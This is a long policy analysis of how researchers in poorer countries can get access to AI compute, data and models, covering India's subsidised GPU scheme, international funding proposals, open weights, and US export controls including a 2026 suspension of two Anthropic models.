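In March 2024 the Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years. The mission mostly rents its chips from companies that bid to supply each type. Start-ups and researchers apply for time on the chips. The government pays 100 percent of the compute cost of training foundation models and 40 percent for other work, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

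The average lowest bid after three rounds was nearly 115 rupees per GPU-hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). With the 40 percent subsidy, a user pays

115 × (1 − 0.4) = 69 rupees

which is close to the 65 rupees the government advertises. That price is an average. Nvidia's H100 drew a lowest bid of about 140 rupees, so at the same subsidy it would cost a researcher 84.

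The IndiaAI Mission first aimed for 10,000 GPUs and has since signed up more than 38,000, according to Business Standard. By June 2025, suppliers had installed only about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved in the first two rounds, as Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reports.

The number of hours that users receive matters more than the number of chips. A minister told parliament in August 2026 that the government had approved 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is a generous average of about 39,000 hours per project. But 38,000 GPUs running all year would provide 333 million hours, so the approved hours are less than 3 percent of one year's capacity.

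The total probably leaves out the 20 foundation-model projects, which the minister listed separately. By the time the mission had allocated about 34,000 GPUs, it had paid out 1.12 billion rupees in subsidies, enough to cover the full average price of 9.7 million GPU-hours. Actual use is therefore probably above 3 percent, but it would have to be many times higher to fill the machines. A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" in India, and the government plans to encourage suppliers to sell spare GPU time abroad at commercial rates.

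Indian companies meanwhile complain of a GPU shortage. The payments firm Juspay expects to wait three to six months for GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), and investors say an engineering team can lose a quarter to such a delay. Companies can face a shortage while public chips sit idle because they may not qualify for those chips or may need a different kind. Juspay wants machines it controls for commercial work that runs continuously, while the mission rents out hours for projects that officials have approved.

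Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small firms, and only 36 to universities, researchers and students. That may reflect who applied, but a scheme with spare capacity could try to recruit more scientists.

In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will buy five years of GPU time in advance and hand it out as applications arrive. This gives suppliers a steady income and moves the risk of idle machines to taxpayers. If the government bought every hour at the average price, the bill would be

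10,000 × 8,760 × 5 × 115 ≈ 50 billion rupees

or nearly half of the mission's whole budget. If users then took up only a tenth of the time, each useful hour would have cost 1,150 rupees. Five years is also a long commitment for chips that may have a useful life of one to three.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the mission spends too much on chips. Compute subsidies take over 40 percent of its budget, although the price of compute would fall without them, while datasets in India's many languages will not appear unless someone pays for them. This argument is persuasive about the balance of spending but less so about timing, because a doctoral student cannot wait several years for cheaper chips. The mission has a data platform, AIKosh, which held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026. According to India's Press Information Bureau, the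 platform's 11,000 registered users had made 26,000 downloads by December 2025, an average of between two and three each.

### Public compute in the United States and Europe

The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Federal agencies contribute time on public supercomputers, and companies donate cloud credits and access to models. US-based researchers apply with a short proposal and receive a fixed allocation. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot started largely with borrowed and donated capacity. This allowed it to start quickly, but it also means that companies can choose what to give and when to stop.

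Europe's AI Factories combine public supercomputers with staff who help start-ups and researchers use them. The EU and participating governments share the cost, and the EU's joint supercomputing body allocates much of the computing time. Small requests go through a quicker process than large ones. The Paris Peace Forum values the Factories and the much larger "gigafactories" together at more than €20 billion, but that figure includes planned machines as well as working ones.

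Access to both schemes depends on where a researcher lives. A researcher in Malawi can usually take part only through a partner at an American or European university, who then has a good deal of influence over the project. Countries with no national scheme need some way to use other countries' computers.

### Pooling compute across borders

India proposed Maitri, a platform through which countries would share compute, data and models, at its AI summit in February 2026. The proposal came from a working group that India chaired with Kenya and Egypt. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) describes it as voluntary, non-binding and modular. Each country would decide what to contribute and under what conditions. This makes joining easy, but researchers could not rely on getting compute from other countries, because no country would have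 to supply any.

At the same event, the Kenyan entrepreneur Shikoh Gitau estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has about 5 percent of that. The need is small enough that about 285 chips running all year could meet it, and India's 38,000 chips could do so in under three days. At $2 an hour, the price in the Chichewa example, the hours would cost $5 million a year.

The estimate probably understates what African researchers would use if more of them had training and data. But even if it is ten times too low, the cost would be $50 million, which a few donors could pay. India doesn't have enough users for its chips, so the obvious first task for Maitri would be to match those chips with African researchers who need them for their projects. Somebody would have to pay, though, because India's subsidised price does not extend to foreign buyers.

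Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance told the same meeting that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical for distant countries such as India and Indonesia to share compute. Such delays matter for a live voice service but barely affect a training job, which may run unattended for 50 hours. Laws that keep data inside a country are a more serious obstacle. Seow's suggestion that organisations combine their demand to negotiate a lower price from cloud companies is more useful for research.

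Gitau was negotiating for 1.5 million GPU-hours through the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and Italy, which would cover 60 percent of Africa's estimated need for a year. In October 2026, UNDP signed a partnership with GSMA, the mobile operators' association, that again made access to compute a priority (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). More work is needed before such an agreement gives students compute they can use.

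Martin Tisné, who founded Current AI, a partnership that funds public datasets and tools, warned about "white elephant" data centres. An African data centre without suitable data, models or staff could sit idle, as some of India's GPUs seem to. Renting computing time first, and building only when people regularly use all of it, would reduce that risk.

### A "CERN for AI"

CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money for machines that no member could easily afford alone. Member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, each has one vote on the governing council, and scientists from all of them share the equipment. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries develop advanced AI together in a broadly similar way. According to a related memo from the Paris Peace Forum, middle powers acting together can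 still afford frontier training, but "the window is closing".

The window has probably narrowed since the memo appeared. If Anthropic's training costs rose as fast as its compute spending, they reached about $16.4 billion in 2026. Twenty governments splitting that equally would each pay $820 million a year, and the total would be many times CERN's annual budget. If they accepted staying a few months behind the frontier, they could spend far less and still have a model that no foreign company could withdraw.

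Physicists share one collider partly because a second would be wasteful, whereas AI researchers benefit from trying many approaches. Members of a shared AI project would also have to agree on where to put the machines, since the host government could cut the others off. French and British researchers are working on a partial solution that lets separate national centres contribute to one training run while each keeps its own data. This is harder to organise because the centres have to exchange updates over long distances.

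Scientists in the poorest countries might benefit little from a joint laboratory if only paying members had access. Malawi, for example, would need a discount or a sponsor. The laboratory's founding agreement could reserve a share of its time for applicants from non-member countries, so that their access would not depend on a favour each year.

### A global fund

The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on financing proposed a Global Fund for AI, a platform to coordinate donors, and a way to match offers of chips or expertise with countries that want them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests raising such money through the World Bank and regional development banks as well as the UN. All of this remains voluntary. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls on the G7 countries to go further and give enforceable guarantees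 of access to compute, data and models.

Fabro Steibel, of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, has proposed a "Gavi for AI", modelled on the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. One group would raise the money and account for it, another would decide which equipment or services to buy, and a third would distribute them. Separating these jobs would make it harder for a donor to steer purchases to its own companies. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) also reports a $10 million commitment by Canadian and British agencies to an "equal compute network". If computing time costs $2 an hour, the full $10 million would cover Africa's estimated need for two years.

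Discounts are easier to get on vaccines than on compute. A manufacturer can sell doses cheaply to poor countries without losing sales in rich ones, because the two groups of buyers are separate. But a cloud company can sell an hour on a chip in Virginia to anyone, and plenty of rich customers currently want it, so a fund would get few discounts on the newest chips. It could get better deals on older chips, off-peak hours and spare capacity such as India's.

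The announced schemes are at very different stages:

| Scheme | Size | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | African leaders proposed it in April 2025 |
| Current AI | $400 million | Initial endowment at its 2025 launch |
| Canadian and British compute network | $10 million | Commitment announced in June 2025 |
| Compute for Africa through the UN and Italy | 1.5 million GPU-hours | Under negotiation in February 2026 |
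| IndiaAI Mission | 9.3 million GPU-hours | Sanctioned for 237 projects by August 2026 |

Only the last row records hours that a government has granted to named users, and its published figure counts hours approved, not hours used.

### Who can pay at each stage

Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, a paper from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, examine how poorer countries could finance compute, data and algorithms. Each of the three passes through the same stages, and the realistic sources of money change along the way:

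| Stage | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | First data centres and access to chips | Collection, storage and rules for use | University research and teaching | Governments and donors, through grants and cheap loans |
| Enhancement | More efficient use | Better quality and compatibility | Prototypes for local problems | Public and private money together, often tied to results |
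| Integration | Expansion and specialisation | Links between sectors | Products and national services | Mostly private investors and lenders |

Rwanda built much of its early digital infrastructure with cheap loans and technical assistance, and its national data centre in a joint venture with Korea Telecom. For the second stage, Velasco and colleagues give the example of a Brazilian challenge that pays research teams only once their software detects illegal deforestation with a specified accuracy. The public therefore does not pay for failed projects, but a team needs money to live on until it is paid. The Malawian lecturer, who earns $200 a month, could not take that risk without a grant.

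The sequence also depends on good projects eventually earning money, and many will not. A speech recogniser for Chichewa may be excellent and still have no commercial market, so it would need public money at every stage. Governments that expect investors to take over could end up abandoning their most useful research tools.

Velasco and colleagues compared nine international funds for health, climate and technology, including Gavi and the Green Climate Fund, to find rules that a new AI fund could adopt. They suggest that no contributor hold more than 20 percent of the votes, that donors renew their pledges every three to five years, and that the fund keep a year of planned spending in reserve. A country would submit a plan covering compute, data and algorithms, which independent experts would review. The fund would usually pay for 12 months, and further money would depend on results.

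The voting limit protects recipients, but it could discourage the biggest donors. A government that supplied half the money but held only a fifth of the votes might prefer to run its own programme. The reserve is also expensive at the start. A fund planning to spend $100 million a year would have to raise $200 million before its first grant.

Velasco and colleagues draw their lessons from other fields, and acknowledge that no published research has systematically tested which kinds of finance build AI capacity in poor countries, or in what order to invest. They also leave training people to later work, although the courses in Malawi and Nigeria suggest that it may be the first thing many researchers need. A country that followed the framework could finance chips, data and prototypes but lack people trained to use them.

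### Sharing profits

Under a windfall clause, which researchers in Oxford developed in 2020, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The money could go to a global fund. Because the promise costs almost nothing when a windfall is unlikely, a company may be more willing to make it early than after it has become rich. In the simplest version, the payment is

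payment = *r* × (profit − threshold)

when profit exceeds the threshold, and zero otherwise. Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year, the threshold is 1 percent of that, and *r* is 20 percent. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would give away 0.2 × ($2.0 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = $160 billion.

No developer is close to owing money under the clause. Anthropic made $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, by its own adjusted accounting. If it made twice that over the full year, its annual profit would still have to grow about 375-fold before it owed anything. The clause is a kind of insurance against extreme concentration, and it will not help researchers this decade unless profits grow enormously.

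It also pays out only if competition fails. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, four firms each have $10 trillion in revenue and 1 percent margins. Each would earn $100 billion and owe nothing, even though AI had transformed the economy. Customers would gain through low prices, but this would raise no money for people who cannot afford AI services.

A company that did owe money could lower its reported profits by spending more on research or moving income to an affiliate, and foreign governments would have little power to make it pay. Tech Policy Press describes a similar difficulty with benefit sharing in general, which must not rely too heavily on American or Chinese control even though those countries host the leading developers.

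A fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally, one of the ideas in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. In a similar domestic arrangement, India's government is set to acquire 1 to 2 percent of the start-up Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

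Shares in AI developers give the public a return before profits become extraordinary, but somebody has to buy them, and growing developers rarely pay dividends. Ownership can also distort competition policy, because a government that earns money from a dominant developer has one more reason not to break it up.

### The Oxford benefit-sharing framework

A workable scheme has to specify what is safe to share as well as who receives it. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), from the same Oxford initiative, defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains and fair access to its opportunities, under safe conditions. Its three aims are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology while building the capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also covers what a recipient country must have in place before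 it can benefit.

If safety is part of benefit sharing, the kind of help offered should depend on its risks. Money doesn't directly give anyone a new weapon, so governments can share it widely. Remote access to models is riskier, and downloaded weights are the riskiest because nobody can recall them. A sensible scheme would therefore share money and ordinary research compute freely, and keep stricter conditions for the few models or projects that could cause great harm.

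*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes more specific proposals from a workshop that contributed to the framework. A public infrastructure initiative would offer compute credits, small efficient models and multilingual datasets, and its first hub might use India's national supercomputers. India would train officials and developers from partner countries. Signatories would commit to open-weight models with responsible licences, and build in consent and safety standards from the start.

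The workshop also called for researchers in Africa, Asia and Latin America to lead a review of what happens after developers release their systems. The review would record benefits as well as harms such as biometric surveillance and exploitative data labelling. It would be cheap and might be the most useful of the proposals, because good rules about which models are safe to share depend on evidence, and little of that evidence now comes from poorer countries.

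Patent pools look less promising. In medicine, several owners pool their patents so that a manufacturer needs only one licence to make a cheap version of a drug. Patents are seldom the main obstacle for an AI laboratory, which would still lack the weights, the training data and the chips if it obtained such a licence. Licences that offer proprietary models at lower prices in poor countries would help more, as would copyright exceptions for research.

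The framework's hardest problem is deciding who judges whether a capability is too dangerous. The developers and governments that hold the technology know most about it, but they may have commercial or political reasons to withhold it. If they decide alone, the third aim could easily override the other two. An independent panel with members from recipient countries, published criteria and a right of appeal would make that less likely.

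### What a university can do with open weights

Open weights are already a large form of benefit sharing. The developer pays for training, and researchers anywhere can download the result without anyone having to allocate access. CSIS's *An Open Door* reports that supporters see this as a way for developing countries to avoid the steep cost of initial training. A university can adapt the model, study its internals, and use it on medical records without sending them elsewhere. It can also publish exact results, because nobody will replace the model without notice during an experiment.

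Hardware sets the limit. A model needs memory for all its parameters, at one byte each in a common compressed format. Retraining every parameter takes about 16 bytes each, because the computer also has to store the planned adjustments and a running history of earlier ones. The table assumes chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, like the H100, and leaves out working space:

| Model size | Memory to run | Chips to run | Memory to retrain fully | Chips to retrain fully |
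|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters (a speech model) | 1.5 GB | An ordinary laptop | 24 GB | 1 |
| 27 billion (Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B) | 27 GB | 1 | 432 GB | 6 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek V3) | 671 GB | 9 | 10.7 TB | 135 |
| 1 trillion | 1 TB | 13 | 16 TB | 200 |

Researchers can avoid most of the cost in the last column by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of extra ones. This often works well for adapting a model to a task or language, but less well for studying how training shapes a model.

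Running the trillion-parameter model on 13 rented chips at $2 an hour each would cost $26 an hour. An eight-hour day would cost $208, slightly more than the Malawian lecturer earns in a month. She could send requests to a commercial host for much less, but she would not have access to the model's internals. Most universities in poor countries would benefit more from being given a good model with 27 billion parameters or fewer.

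In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Rozenshtein and Sharma assess openness component by component, because a developer can publish one part of a system and keep another secret. The missing parts limit what a scientist can conclude. Suppose the lecturer finds that a model makes many mistakes in Chichewa. Without the training data, she cannot tell whether the developer had too little Chichewa text or accidentally filtered it out. If the model scores surprisingly well on her test, she cannot tell whether it learned the language or the developer trained it on the test questions.

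*Democratizing AI* (2024) points out that reproducing a model takes more than its weights. The weights contain no record of the failed attempts, the order of the data or the settings that made the training work. A university that wants to learn how to build models would gain more from a small model with its data, code and logs than from a large one without them. Groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience have released models with this kind of material.

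Free models also depend on software that somebody has to maintain. Tisné noted that companies fund the best-known open-source projects, while volunteers often maintain the components those projects rely on. Paying those volunteers would help researchers in every country, because software, unlike a GPU, can be used in many places at once.

### Whether indebted governments should build or adopt

In the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (November 2026), the economist David Grigorian questions whether poor countries should try to build much AI of their own. His reasons are that public debt is already high across much of the developing world and that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy badly. He wants these countries to adopt existing technology instead, by improving governance and creating conditions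 in which businesses can use AI productively.

The budget figures support him. Sirimanne and Tesfachew write in *How developing countries can make the most of AI* that wages and debt service take up to 80 percent of public spending in many developing economies, and they recommend deploying existing frontier models. Building can also involve tax breaks, which leave less money for schools but are easy to miss because they don't appear in the budget as spending. The World Bank cites a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud and data-centre companies, and warns that governments competing with such offers could take on much of the risk while firms keep much of the return.

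AI also gets cheaper the longer a country waits. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $20,000 today would cost $2,000 next year. Velasco and colleagues accept that spending on health, education and basic infrastructure may offer more predictable returns in the meantime.

The main reply is that a country that only adopts foreign models will stay dependent. *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* calls for investment in domestic research so that countries rely less on large technology companies. *Artificial Intelligence as Economic Infrastructure* argues that recurring payments for foreign models leave less room to develop local skills. A government that used Claude Fable 5.2 to answer 100 million questions a year from the public, at 1,000 output tokens each, would pay $4 million a year and own none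 of the technology.

At the average price of open models, the same service would cost $13,000. The recurring bill is therefore a weaker argument than when only closed models were good enough. Dependence is more dangerous when officials can't tell whether a system works in local languages, or when changing supplier would mean rebuilding everything. Owning a data centre doesn't solve either problem, but trained people, local test data and contracts the government can leave would help with both.

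India's experience shows how easily a company subsidized to build models can move toward adopting other developers' models. Sarvam received public compute to develop Indian models, and it has launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It also plans to host open-weight models from other developers, some of them Chinese. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan call questions about this legitimate but put more weight on the lack of a wider industry around the chosen companies. Hosting good foreign models may be what Indian customers need, but it is a poor return on a subsidy meant to create an alternative to them, unless the engineers learn enough to build the next Indian model.

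Grigorian's objection is strongest against national data centres, long tax holidays and attempts to train a frontier model. It is much weaker against research access, which costs far less. Meeting Gitau's estimate for the whole of Africa would cost about $5 million a year, and a 100-hour Chichewa dataset costs $625 to transcribe. An indebted government could reasonably adopt foreign models for its hospitals and ministries while paying for a few thousand hours of rented compute, open datasets and courses at its universities. The scientists trained this way would also be best able to advise it on which models to buy.

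## How governments decide who gets access

A country that rents chips and adopts foreign models can lose both when another government changes its rules. In June 2026, an American order about foreign users took Anthropic's two best models offline for the whole world within hours. What a government can take away depends on what the researcher is using:

| What a researcher uses | How a foreign government can interfere | What still works afterwards |
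|---|---|---|
| Chips her university owns | Refuse licences for new chips and spare parts | The chips, until they fail or become outdated |
| Chips rented from a foreign cloud | Order the cloud company to close the account | Any data and models she has copied elsewhere |
| Downloaded weights | Block later releases, or stop companies from hosting them | Her copy |
| A model served online | Order the developer to shut her out | Only the answers she has saved |

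### Chip licences

Under export controls, a government lists goods by their technical specifications, and companies need a licence to send them to certain countries or buyers. Officials can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. American rules also apply after the goods have left the country, so a dealer in Singapore may need the US government's permission to resell an Nvidia chip to a Chinese company.

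Since October 2023, the United States has rated AI chips mainly by their total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,824, well above the main threshold of 4,800. The older A100 scores 4,992, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, scores 2,368. Although the H20 falls below the threshold, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter in April 2025 requiring a licence for it. Such a letter can control one company's product immediately, without a new public rule. Commerce used the same instrument against Anthropic 14 months later.

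The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have applied to most poorer countries. It would have let close allies buy chips freely, capped sales to most other countries, and continued to shut out China and Russia. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer would not have needed a licence. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, lists possible replacements, including licences for every country, an end to the exemption for small orders, and controls aimed at smuggling hotspots in Southeast Asia. Ending the exemption would be hardest on universities, which would face the same procedure to buy eight chips as a company buying 8,000.

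The US government then made decisions country by country and chip by chip. In November 2025 it authorised state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. In January 2026 it began reviewing licences case by case for sales to China of chips as powerful as the H200, which has the same processing score as the H100 but more memory. Trump had announced a month earlier that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says that American controls, particularly on China, have swung from one extreme to the other. This makes it hard for foreign laboratories to plan purchases several years ahead.

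The US government also promotes AI exports. Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created in July 2025, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a package of chips, models, data systems and security. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that officials should use the program as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. This matters for poor countries because companies left to themselves will mostly sell to buyers who can already pay.

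### Published and unpublished weights

A government can require a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad, much as it can for a chip design. The Diffusion Rule would have required one for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, partly because nobody can enforce a licence for a file that thousands of people already have.

Governments therefore lose most of their control over a model once it is published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Websites that host models are an obvious chokepoint. If the United States ordered Hugging Face to remove a Chinese model, downloading it would become less convenient, but researchers could still get it from Alibaba's ModelScope or from one another.

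American law makes it difficult to stop a release of open-weight models. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Weights might also count as speech under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers this unclear and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. Both obstacles help foreign researchers, but they do not guarantee that companies will keep publishing weights.

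### The executive order of June 2

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

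Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get early access, and the government helps choose those partners. The public may wait longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's summary, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

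### The order to Anthropic

Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Officials would consider licences case by case. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which was relaying Bloomberg's report of the letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the requirement the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

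The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even when the exchange happens in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A Kenyan doctoral student in Boston on a student visa could therefore lose access to a model that American classmates could still use. Anthropic's foreign employees were in the same position.

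Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Even a check that caught 99 percent of foreign users would have been risky, because if there were 50 million of them, 500,000 would get through, each a possible violation. Greenberg Traurig adds that companies had built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee might send requests to Fable without knowing it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

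Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details, but that officials seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In the case Anthropic reviewed, a user asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. The government did not publish its evidence. If Anthropic's account is right, blocking Fable did little to stop hackers, who could have used a different model.

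The legal basis was also disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule on military intelligence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the second choice odd because the rule concerns users from a set list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order instead covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident.

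A harder legal question is whether using a model online counts as exporting it. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that export rules have long covered software but were designed for transferring a particular item from one party to another. When someone in Paris queries Claude, the weights stay on a server and only text crosses the border. Anthropic complied with the order, and Commerce lifted it before the question was settled.

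Commerce first let Anthropic restore access for named trusted partners. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department then removed the controls on 30 June after a security review. The models returned on 1 July. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, another law firm's analysis, notes that the settlement consisted of commitments between Anthropic and the government. The settlement gave no company a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal the next time, and Anthropic's customers had no part in it.

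### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government vetted the partners. The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

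In the article, Adam Conner of the liberal think tank argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together did. Whatever the executive order says, a government request works much like a licence if a company cannot safely refuse it. OpenAI could in theory have refused, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened it. But the government had just shut down its main rival's best models, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree.

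Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Democrats in Congress were still asking for answers that month (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

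Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner suggests that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, perhaps because his family had invested in the first company. Even honest officials could affect competition, because a bank or software company chosen as a trusted partner gets the new model before its rivals.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set by statute. Conner similarly wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overturn the restrictions. These safeguards would mainly protect American companies. A university in Dhaka has no representation in Congress and probably couldn't afford to sue, so it would benefit only if the restricted company chose to defend its foreign customers.

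### What allied governments lost

The June order applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy, all American allies, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Human Events, a partisan American site relaying another outlet's report, said during the shutdown that the administration would not give these governments access to the models either (*Trump admin will not give G7 allies access*, 2026).

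Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet British users lost access along with everyone else. Key (2026) asked in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* whether the country was ready to be cut off from the latest technology. The News International reports that French and German intelligence agencies turned to European companies.

The direct loss was small for most researchers, who went without two models for less than three weeks and still had older ones. The Malawian lecturer could have continued fine-tuning her speech model without noticing. But a scientist in the middle of an experiment on Fable would have had to stop or start again with another model, and a hospital that relied on it would have needed a replacement the same evening. The larger consequence is that foreign governments now have to plan for another order. A country with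 little influence in Washington should not expect an exemption if close allies could not get one.

Stratfor warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese companies win foreign customers. An 18-day shutdown equals about a fifth of the lead that the best closed model had over open ones in early December. Repeated delays would do more damage, especially if customers started choosing suppliers for reliability rather than quality.

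### China's offer

Chinese developers publish most of the leading open weights, and Washington cannot cut off other countries' access to them. But Beijing can restrict the next generation of models. Its commerce ministry's October proposal would automatically approve open-source technology, but officials could end that approval if they decided that a model was too valuable or too dangerous to publish. Developers might also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons.

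China also wants more say in writing the rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to narrow the AI gap between countries and coordinate their rules, and left the details to talks with governments that wanted to join. Those details matter more to poor countries than the stated aims. An organisation with its own budget and a duty to share compute could help their researchers directly, while one that only held conferences would mostly give China another diplomatic forum. Equal votes would not give members an equal say if China supplied nearly all the money and could withhold it.

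Some American politicians see Chinese open-weight models as a threat even when Americans run them on their own machines. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use these models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Record reported that the chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. They warn that removing Chinese models later could take years.

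Under the recommendations, a university in Nairobi could still use Kimi or Qwen, but its American partners might not be able to. If a joint project received federal contract money, the Kenyan team might have to rebuild its software on another model. The proposal for more American open models would help the team by letting it choose between suppliers in two countries. Amazon's Ergo already offers part of that choice, although it is further behind the frontier than the best Chinese models.

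### What the United Nations can do

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, and their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against the appointments.

The panel can give every government the same evidence, including figures on computing clusters and neglected languages that some ministries could never collect themselves. But it cannot inspect a model, make a developer hand over data or order a country to sell chips. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI, which are among the main reasons governments give for export controls.

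The July 2026 dialogue in Geneva ended with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. Developing countries could object publicly to being cut off, but they could not overturn a licensing decision. The dialogue may still help them find allies, compare terms and learn which offers of compute are real.

The next test is the review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology that the Assembly adopted in 2024. Governments are due to hold the review during the session that opens in September 2027. Disagreement about how to follow up the Compact began during its drafting, when critics feared that it would duplicate the World Summit on the Information Society and shift decisions to negotiations between governments in New York. The World Summit is an older UN process in which companies and civil society have a larger role. Duplication would be a practical problem for small delegations,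 which cannot send experts to both processes.

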